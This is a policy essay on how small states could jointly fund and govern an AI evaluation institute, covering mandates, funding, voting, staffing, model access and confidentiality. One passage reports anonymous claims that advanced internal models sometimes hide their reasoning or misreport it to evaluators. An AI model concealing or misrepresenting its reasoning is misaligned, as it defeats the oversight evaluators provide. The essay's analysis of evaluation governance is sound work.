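The cases could begin with a dispute over the Commission's authority. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the AI Act's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The companies might answer any charge by saying that the agents were still part of an experiment. The Commission could reply that the experiment stopped being internal when the agents reached other people's computers. Whichever side is right, the Commission has the resources to argue the point for years, and a regulator in a country of half a million people probably would not.

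### Proposals for Africa, Southeast Asia and middle powers

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) called for an African AI safety institute and for tests in more than 25 African languages. Neither this proposal by researchers nor the African Union's AI strategy is legally binding, so governments would need a separate agreement to create the institute and would have to decide who pays for it. If the institute ran the language tests on its own computers, it would have the control over testing that Kenya lacked in the Network's joint exercises.

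In Southeast Asia, Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN to promote a regional AI safety network. ASEAN decides by consensus and its AI guide is voluntary, so governments in the network would most likely exchange methods and advice and each pay for their own part. Singapore could test models for the group, as it did for the Network. Its neighbours would then get results quickly, but they would need a way to check them.

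IAPS, a think tank, has suggested that the Network adopt tiers of membership and a secretariat. The secretariat could organise the work between meetings, which Britain now does as coordinator, and the members would presumably have to fund it. The proposal would not make the Network's findings binding, and the national institutes would still run the tests.

Tiers could let small states join without an institute of their own. A government in the lowest tier might receive results and training, and send a language expert to an exercise. But it might stay there permanently, with no say over which models the others test or how they score the answers. A clear route upwards, such as the right to lead one part of an exercise after taking part in two others, would reduce this risk.

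People also discussed a wider coalition of middle powers in 2026, countries with substantial money and expertise but much less than the United States or China. The idea has no legal status, and it is still undecided who would pay and whether the coalition would test models. Small states might gain better access to models as junior partners, but the countries that paid most would expect to set the priorities.

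An Oxford-led blueprint from November 2025 is instead about several countries building advanced AI together. The partners could share computing power and staff, which testing also needs. They would still need a separate evaluator, because a coalition that had spent heavily on a model would be reluctant to find it unsafe.

### Why not rely on larger states' results?

A small state could avoid most of this expense by reading what larger countries publish about a model, just as small medicines authorities use larger regulators' reviews. The case for this is strong when testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone write a computer virus in London can do the same in Bridgetown. Repeating the test in Barbados would be expensive and would probably give the same answer.

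The case is weaker for judging how well a system serves local people. The Caribbean AI Task Force points out that speech and language models perform measurably worse on Caribbean English and Creoles than on the dialects their developers mainly used. It also cites a UN scientific panel's finding that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Saint Lucia could not learn from a British test result whether a benefits chatbot understands its Creole speakers.

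Testing this takes fairly little work. Suppose the chatbot gives wrong advice in 5% of its answers in standard English and 10% in Creole. Testers would need about 435 questions in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes per answer, one person could check all 870 answers in about 73 hours, or roughly two working weeks. Countries could share the questions and the scoring method, and each could supply people who speak its own Creole.

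A small state that relies on others also has no control over what it receives. A larger country tests the models and risks that worry its own government, and it can stop publishing its results, as the US testing centre reportedly has. A small state that wants a different question answered has to ask the larger country for a favour. Fifteen states asking together might have more success, especially if they could offer language data or trained reviewers in return.

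The Task Force's broadest reply is that countries that only receive results will always be "rule-takers". This is probably true of standards and treaties, but a government can argue about those at the UN without a testing unit. The argument therefore supports a common CARICOM negotiating position more than it supports a shared evaluator.

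## What should a shared AI evaluation institute copy from these bodies, and what can it not copy?

Small states that found a shared institute to test AI models could copy how existing shared banks, courts and technical regulators divide costs, votes and appointments among their members. Those bodies offer much less guidance on dealing with AI developers, because the institute could not force most developers to cooperate.

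### Does the argument from precedent hold?

The argument has four premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

1. Testing AI models has large fixed costs, as regulating banks or medicines does, so small states save money by sharing the work.
2. A shared AI institute would face the older bodies' problems: interfering governments, members of unequal means and disputes over powers.
3. The older bodies' rules eased those problems.
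4. The same rules would work in the same way for AI.

A shared institute would have fixed costs, even though a single assessment can take surprisingly little labour. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or 27.5 weeks of one person's work. METR had the advantage of years spent evaluating AI companies' models, as Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Keeping experienced evaluators employed and up to date between assessments is the expensive part, and several states can share that cost.

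But high fixed costs do not prove that small states should test models themselves. A failing bank in Antigua needs a supervisor with legal power there, whereas a larger state's findings about a model's dangerous abilities apply in every country. Members should therefore compare the cost of a shared institute with the near-zero cost of reading another state's results.

A shared AI institute would almost certainly face the same problems as the older bodies. Ministers would have much the same reasons to pressure it as they have to pressure a central bank, and the member that paid most would expect the most influence. It would also need protection from developers and from the governments of the countries where those developers operate.

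The evidence that the older rules worked is mixed. The Eastern Caribbean dollar has held its value for 50 years, but a clear ban on political instructions did not stop West African presidents from using their central bank against Mali. Some bodies may have survived because their members had no good alternative. A country that leaves the ECCB has to replace its currency. Leaving an AI institute would be easier, because a former member could still read whatever the institute published. The same rules would therefore probably do less to keep members in an AI institute.

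The unstated premise is the weakest, because many of the older rules rely on legal powers that an AI institute would lack.

### Permission to inspect

A bank in Saint Lucia needs a licence from the ECCB, which can inspect the bank and, in an emergency, take it over. The leading AI developers, by contrast, are few, and nearly all small states would be dealing with foreign ones. Those companies can usually refuse to let a government test a model unless a law like the EU's AI Act applies.

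Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has far more funding than any institute small states could afford, had trouble getting early access to new models in 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in early September Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release tests for the first time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models. Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

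The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In a written answer in December, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said the institute was still testing the most capable models before deployment. The interruption was short, but a developer can release a model in a few weeks. Eight small states would have had less bargaining power than Britain.

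Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies with the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and too close socially to the people it evaluates.

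The objection about authority is hard to answer. The objection about independence has looked somewhat weaker since November, when METR publicly questioned Anthropic's own account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

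### Evidence that members may never see

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal information, including the computing power used in training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's list as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But readers saw little of this. Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

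METR published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers.

A committee of Britain's House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If a committee of the British parliament has to ask twice, a minister from a country of 100,000 people could easily be given a conclusion with no way to check it.

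### Models that change quickly or stay private

METR's review of the models from mid-July came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. The Caribbean's medicine reviewers have at times been as slow, but a medicine stays the same for years, while an AI developer may have replaced a model by the time its review appears.

Some models never reach the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people. According to them, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, many employees no longer believe these can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, so the details are hard to check, but Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

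An institute that got access to models only shortly before release would miss those that developers use internally but never release. Medicines regulators rarely face this problem because a drug company earns nothing from a drug it never sells, whereas an AI developer can use an unreleased model every day in its own research.

### A mandate for eight states

A hypothetical institute has eight members and a budget of US$10 million a year. One member pays half, and the other seven pay about US$0.71 million each. Each clause of its founding agreement could draw on the older bodies. The terms below are inferences from those bodies' experience, except where a named source proposes them.

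The ECCB's founders left it unclear who would have the last word on bank supervision, and the members took decades to settle the matter. An AI institute's agreement should specify exactly what it may test and whether its findings bind anyone. The main options are these:

| Mandate | What members gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test products that governments want to buy, in local languages | Results that larger states are unlikely to supply | Little information about dangerous abilities |
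| Add tests for dangerous abilities | A check on larger states' results | Rare specialists, tight security and developers' consent |
| Add power to order changes or withdrawals | Findings that companies must act on | New laws in all eight states, and some companies may leave the market |

Product testing is probably the best place to start. A small team could repeat a sample of the tests that larger states run for dangerous abilities. The institute could take on binding powers later, once it has a record that members trust.

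The mandate should cover models that developers use internally as well as those on sale, so that the institute can accept an offer to study an unreleased one. AI also changes too fast for every parliament to have to approve each change to the mandate. Members could list the risks to test in an annex that six of the eight can revise, and require unanimity only for new legal powers. The drawback is that six members could steer the institute towards work that the other two do not want to fund.

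### Who chooses the director?

The Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ) offers a better model for appointing and removing a director than the ECCB, where ministers appoint the Governor and decide whether to renew the term. Universities, professional bodies and a regional organisation could nominate most of the panel that selects the director. The director could serve a single six-year term, with dismissal only for incapacity or misconduct and only after an independent inquiry. A mediocre director would be hard to remove, which is a real drawback in a field that moves this quickly.

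Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in AI because many people who can judge an advanced model have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The institute could go further by barring its evaluators from holding equity in any developer and its director from joining one for two years after leaving. Stricter rules, such as a ban on anyone who has ever worked for a developer, would shrink an already small field of candidates.

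The agreement should also name an outside body to investigate complaints about the director, because the CCJ has no good way to handle complaints about its President.

### A levy, a commitment or an endowment

Pacific governments have shown how easily a large contributor can withhold its yearly payment, and the CCJ's founders tried to prevent this with an endowment. Any of four arrangements could provide the same US$10 million a year. The table is based on an assumed investment return of 3.4% a year above inflation and assumed costs that rise only with inflation.

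| Arrangement | Largest payer (US$ million) | Each other member (US$ million) | Next year's income if the largest payer stops (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly levy | 5 a year | 0.71 a year | 5 |
| Five-year commitment, paid yearly | 5 a year | 0.71 a year | 5, plus a legal claim for the rest |
| Five years paid in advance | 23.4 at the start | 3.3 at the start | 10, until the five years end |
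| Endowment | 147 at the start | 21 at the start | 10 |

The levy is the easiest to both start and stop. If the largest payer withheld its money, the other seven would have to double their payments or halve the institute's budget.

Under a five-year commitment, a government that refuses to pay breaches the agreement, but the institute still lacks the money. As the renewal date approaches, governments can also again threaten to stop paying. Members could extend the commitment by a year every year, so that a government that stopped extending would still owe four years of payments.

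An endowment would need about US$294 million (10 ÷ 0.034), so members would have to pay more than 29 years of contributions at once. It would protect the institute best, but it is less suited to AI than to a court. If testing costs grew by 10% a year above inflation, because newer models need longer and harder tests, the money would run out in about 17 years. Members might also find after five years that they need a different kind of institute from the one they endowed.

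Combining an endowment with five-year commitments looks more realistic. An endowment of about US$88 million would provide US$3 million a year for the director and a core staff, and the commitments would supply the other US$7 million. If the largest payer stopped paying, the institute would keep US$6.5 million a year, compared with US$5 million without an endowment. But the largest payer would have to contribute US$44 million at the start, and the others US$6.3 million each.

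Members could instead cap each member's share of the budget at a quarter. If the other seven members still paid US$5 million in total, the largest payer would add US$1.67 million, bringing the budget to US$6.67 million. The institute would depend less on one government, but it would do a third less work.

### Votes

The ECCB gives each minister one vote, whatever the size of the territory, and requires wider agreement for more serious decisions. An AI institute can copy most of this, but governments should not vote on individual tests. If each of eight members independently supported 95% of the proposed tests, a unanimity rule would block about a third of them (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). A council that met twice a year would also be too slow to approve tests.

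The institute's council could approve a yearly testing programme by a two-thirds vote and let the director choose which models to test. Budget increases could require the votes of two-thirds of the members, and those members would have to contribute at least two-thirds of the budget. The largest contributor could then refuse to pay more, but could not stop a test.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposes tiers of membership that would leave most small states without a vote, because only members with an established national institute or equivalent would have one. It also mentions an earlier suggestion that regional institutes could represent many countries, which would let eight small states join the Network together.

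### When the largest payer objects

Suppose that in its second year the institute finds that a widely used AI system leaks patients' records. The developer is planning a data centre in the largest payer's territory, and that country's minister asks the institute not to publish. What happens next depends on who controls publication:

| Publication rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All members must agree | The largest payer blocks the report |
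| Majority, with votes in proportion to payments | The largest payer has half the votes and blocks the report |
| Majority, with one vote each | The other seven can publish |
| The director decides, and members can delay for 30 days | The report comes out within 30 days of its completion |

Letting the director decide protects the finding best but places a lot of trust in one person. The developer and the members should therefore see a draft and have two weeks to correct factual errors. Members could use the 30 days to ask for cuts on security grounds, and the institute would publish a notice of any cut.

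The minister can still retaliate through the budget. Under a yearly levy, the country could withhold US$5 million the following January. The staff know this when they write their report, and the greatest danger may be that they soften it, since nobody outside would notice. Under a five-year commitment, the country still owes US$15 million for the remaining three years, and under an endowment it has nothing left to withhold.

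It could retaliate in other ways if it also housed the institute's computers or provided most of its experts on loan. The agreement should spread these roles among the members, even if a single site would be cheaper.

### Employ staff or borrow them?

The Pacific's aviation office sends experts to its members. The AI institute could instead bring in national officials on secondment. Permanent staff build up experience and work only for the institute. Secondees cost the institute less and take their skills home, but their governments could recall them after an unwelcome finding.

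A permanent core with a few secondees would give the members some of both. Twelve evaluators at a hypothetical cost of US$250,000 each would take US$3 million of the budget. If each worked 44 weeks a year, they would have time for about 19 assessments the size of METR's. The institute would probably do far fewer, because too few developers would be willing to give it access.

Secondments should last a fixed two years, and home governments should agree not to recall anyone early or ask to see confidential results. Paying home governments US$80,000 a year to replace each of eight secondees would cost an extra US$0.64 million a year.

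### Access to models and computing power

When larger authorities withheld confidential files, the Caribbean's medicine reviewers could still use public documents. AI evaluators often have less information. Adan and colleagues found no African project with documented access to unreleased model versions or to the internals of closed models, so the projects' evidence arrived after developers had decided to release.

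An institute of small states has four main ways to get access:

- It can sign voluntary agreements with developers. These are quick to arrange, but a developer can end them or, as Britain found, come under pressure from its own government.
- Members can refuse to buy AI systems from companies that deny the institute access. This costs members some useful products if a company calls their bluff.
- It can ask a larger state's institute to run tests on its behalf. The members then depend on that state's priorities and on its own access.
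- It can test open models without anyone's permission, but the most capable closed models stay out of reach.

A purchasing rule would work best for ordinary products, because companies want government contracts. It would give members little influence over a model that a developer keeps for itself.

Adan and colleagues want developers' long-term access terms to cover a model's internals when a test requires it. Such access is likely to matter more in future. People told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, so an evaluator who can only ask questions may be misled. The developer would want stronger security in return, leaving the institute less money for tests.

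The institute should pay for its computing power. Anthropic let METR use its models free of charge, but evaluators who rely on such gifts may have to stop work if the gifts end. Renting from two suppliers gives some protection against losing access and avoids owning equipment that soon becomes outdated, although renting costs more than owning if the institute uses the capacity all year.

### What can the institute keep secret?

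A central bank also holds confidential information, but it can share its reserve figures with eight finance ministers without helping a rival bank. An AI evaluation institute's information would be riskier to share, because details of how a developer trains its models could help a competitor, and details of a successful cyberattack test could help a criminal.

METR's terms are a reasonable minimum. A developer may remove sensitive details, and the evaluator may disclose the removal and say whether its findings depend on those details. The terms don't let anyone else check the evidence, so members of a shared institute may want stronger terms.

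An official from each member could read the full report in confidence. Byrne makes a similar argument for his committee, since a company can withhold material from publication and still show it privately to people whose job is to scrutinise it. But if each office had a 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak across eight offices would be about 15%. Adan, Guest and Araujo warn that companies may be less willing to agree to tests if they know more governments will see the results.

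A cheaper compromise would be to let two outside experts, chosen by the members and acceptable to the developer, read everything. They would report only whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This would not satisfy a government that wants to judge for itself, but it would catch a careless or overconfident evaluator.

### Keeping someone at home who can use the results

The Caribbean's medicine reviewers found that good advice does little for a government that cannot act on it. Each member of the AI institute should therefore name an office that must answer every recommendation within 60 days and give reasons. The institute could publish a list of offices that did not reply. This would embarrass overworked officials as well as negligent ones, so each member should also agree to employ at least one person who can understand a technical report.

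Recommendations about AI models also go out of date faster than recommendations about medicines. Each one could lapse after six months, or as soon as the developer makes a major change to the model. Short expiry dates would mean more retesting, and a small ministry might struggle to keep up with the notices.

Adan and colleagues distinguish standing capacity from project money, which can pay for a good study but rarely keeps the team together afterwards. Kenya's institute, for example, has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years but no documented computing power of its own. A shared institute would hold most of this capacity centrally for its members. Each member should still occasionally lead one part of a test so that its own officials keep up their skills.

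### Disputes and departures

West Africa's monetary union court took nearly four years to decide Mali's case. If a ruling on an AI model took that long, nobody would still be using the model. A single standing arbitrator could decide disputes over access and publication within 30 days, while a tribunal of three, like the ECCB's, could take longer to decide disputes over money and powers. Fast decisions will sometimes be wrong, so the arbitrator should be able to delay a report but not suppress it.

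Arbitrators should stay in office until someone replaces them, because southern African leaders stopped their tribunal by leaving its seats empty. The agreement should also forbid members to cut off a government's services over unrelated politics, as happened to Mali and Niger. Some democracies might refuse to share an institute with a military government on those terms. They could insist on a narrow exception that lets members withhold security secrets from that government while it still receives ordinary product tests.

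Leaving an AI institute would be easier than leaving a shared currency, so the exit clause matters more for keeping members in. The ECCB requires one year's notice and the CCJ five. A five-year funding commitment would be worth little if the largest contributor could leave after one year, so the notice period should be at least as long as the commitment. Such a long notice period may deter cautious governments. An optional review after two years, when members could leave easily, would lower the risk of joining but leave the budget uncertain at the start.

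The institute, not its host, should own the test questions, software and equipment, so that no member is as vulnerable to a split as New Zealand would have been in the planned medicines agency. A departing member could take a copy of the shared tools and its own language data. To give members a reason to stay, the institute could brief them early and test products they want to buy, while still publishing its main findings.

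### Which states should build one?

Relying on a larger state's institute costs little more than the salary of someone who can read its reports. It makes sense for very small countries without close regional partners, and for nearly all small states when the question is whether a model has dangerous abilities. According to UK Parliament, Britain's institute also plans to publish details of new international technical standards before the next G20 summit, and small states could adopt such standards instead of writing their own. But a country that relied on British tests would have had no results for a new model during the weeks when Britain lacked access to it.

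States could also jointly hire private evaluators. At US$250,000 per person-year, the labour for an assessment the size of METR's would cost about US$156,000, or less than US$20,000 for each of eight states. Computing power, fees and preparation would raise the price, though probably not to US$10 million a year. METR accepts no payment, so the states would have to persuade it to work for free or hire someone else. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Members would need to know how much of an evaluator's income comes from developers. The developer could still refuse to give the evaluator access.

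| | Pooled institute | Reliance | Joint contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | Members and the director | The larger state | Members, for each contract |
| Who can interrupt the work | Developers or a large payer | Developers or the larger state | Developers or the evaluator |
| What remains after five years | Staff, tests and experience | The ability to read results | Reports, and test questions if members own them |
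| Best suited to | States with continuing needs and a record of cooperation | Very small or isolated states | States that share one problem but little else |

A joint contract would also be a sensible trial for governments considering an institute. Eight health ministries about to buy the same hospital software could pay for one test in their own languages and see whether they can agree on what to publish. If they cannot manage that, a treaty is unlikely to help.

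A permanent institute fits the Caribbean better than most regions because its governments already share courts, technical agencies and many languages. A budget of US$10 million a year would cost CARICOM's 17 million people about 60 US cents each. Pacific states also have long experience of sharing institutions, but donors would probably pay most of the cost and expect some say over the tests. Malta and Estonia have the least reason to build another institute, since the EU's regulator can demand the access that eight small states would have to request.
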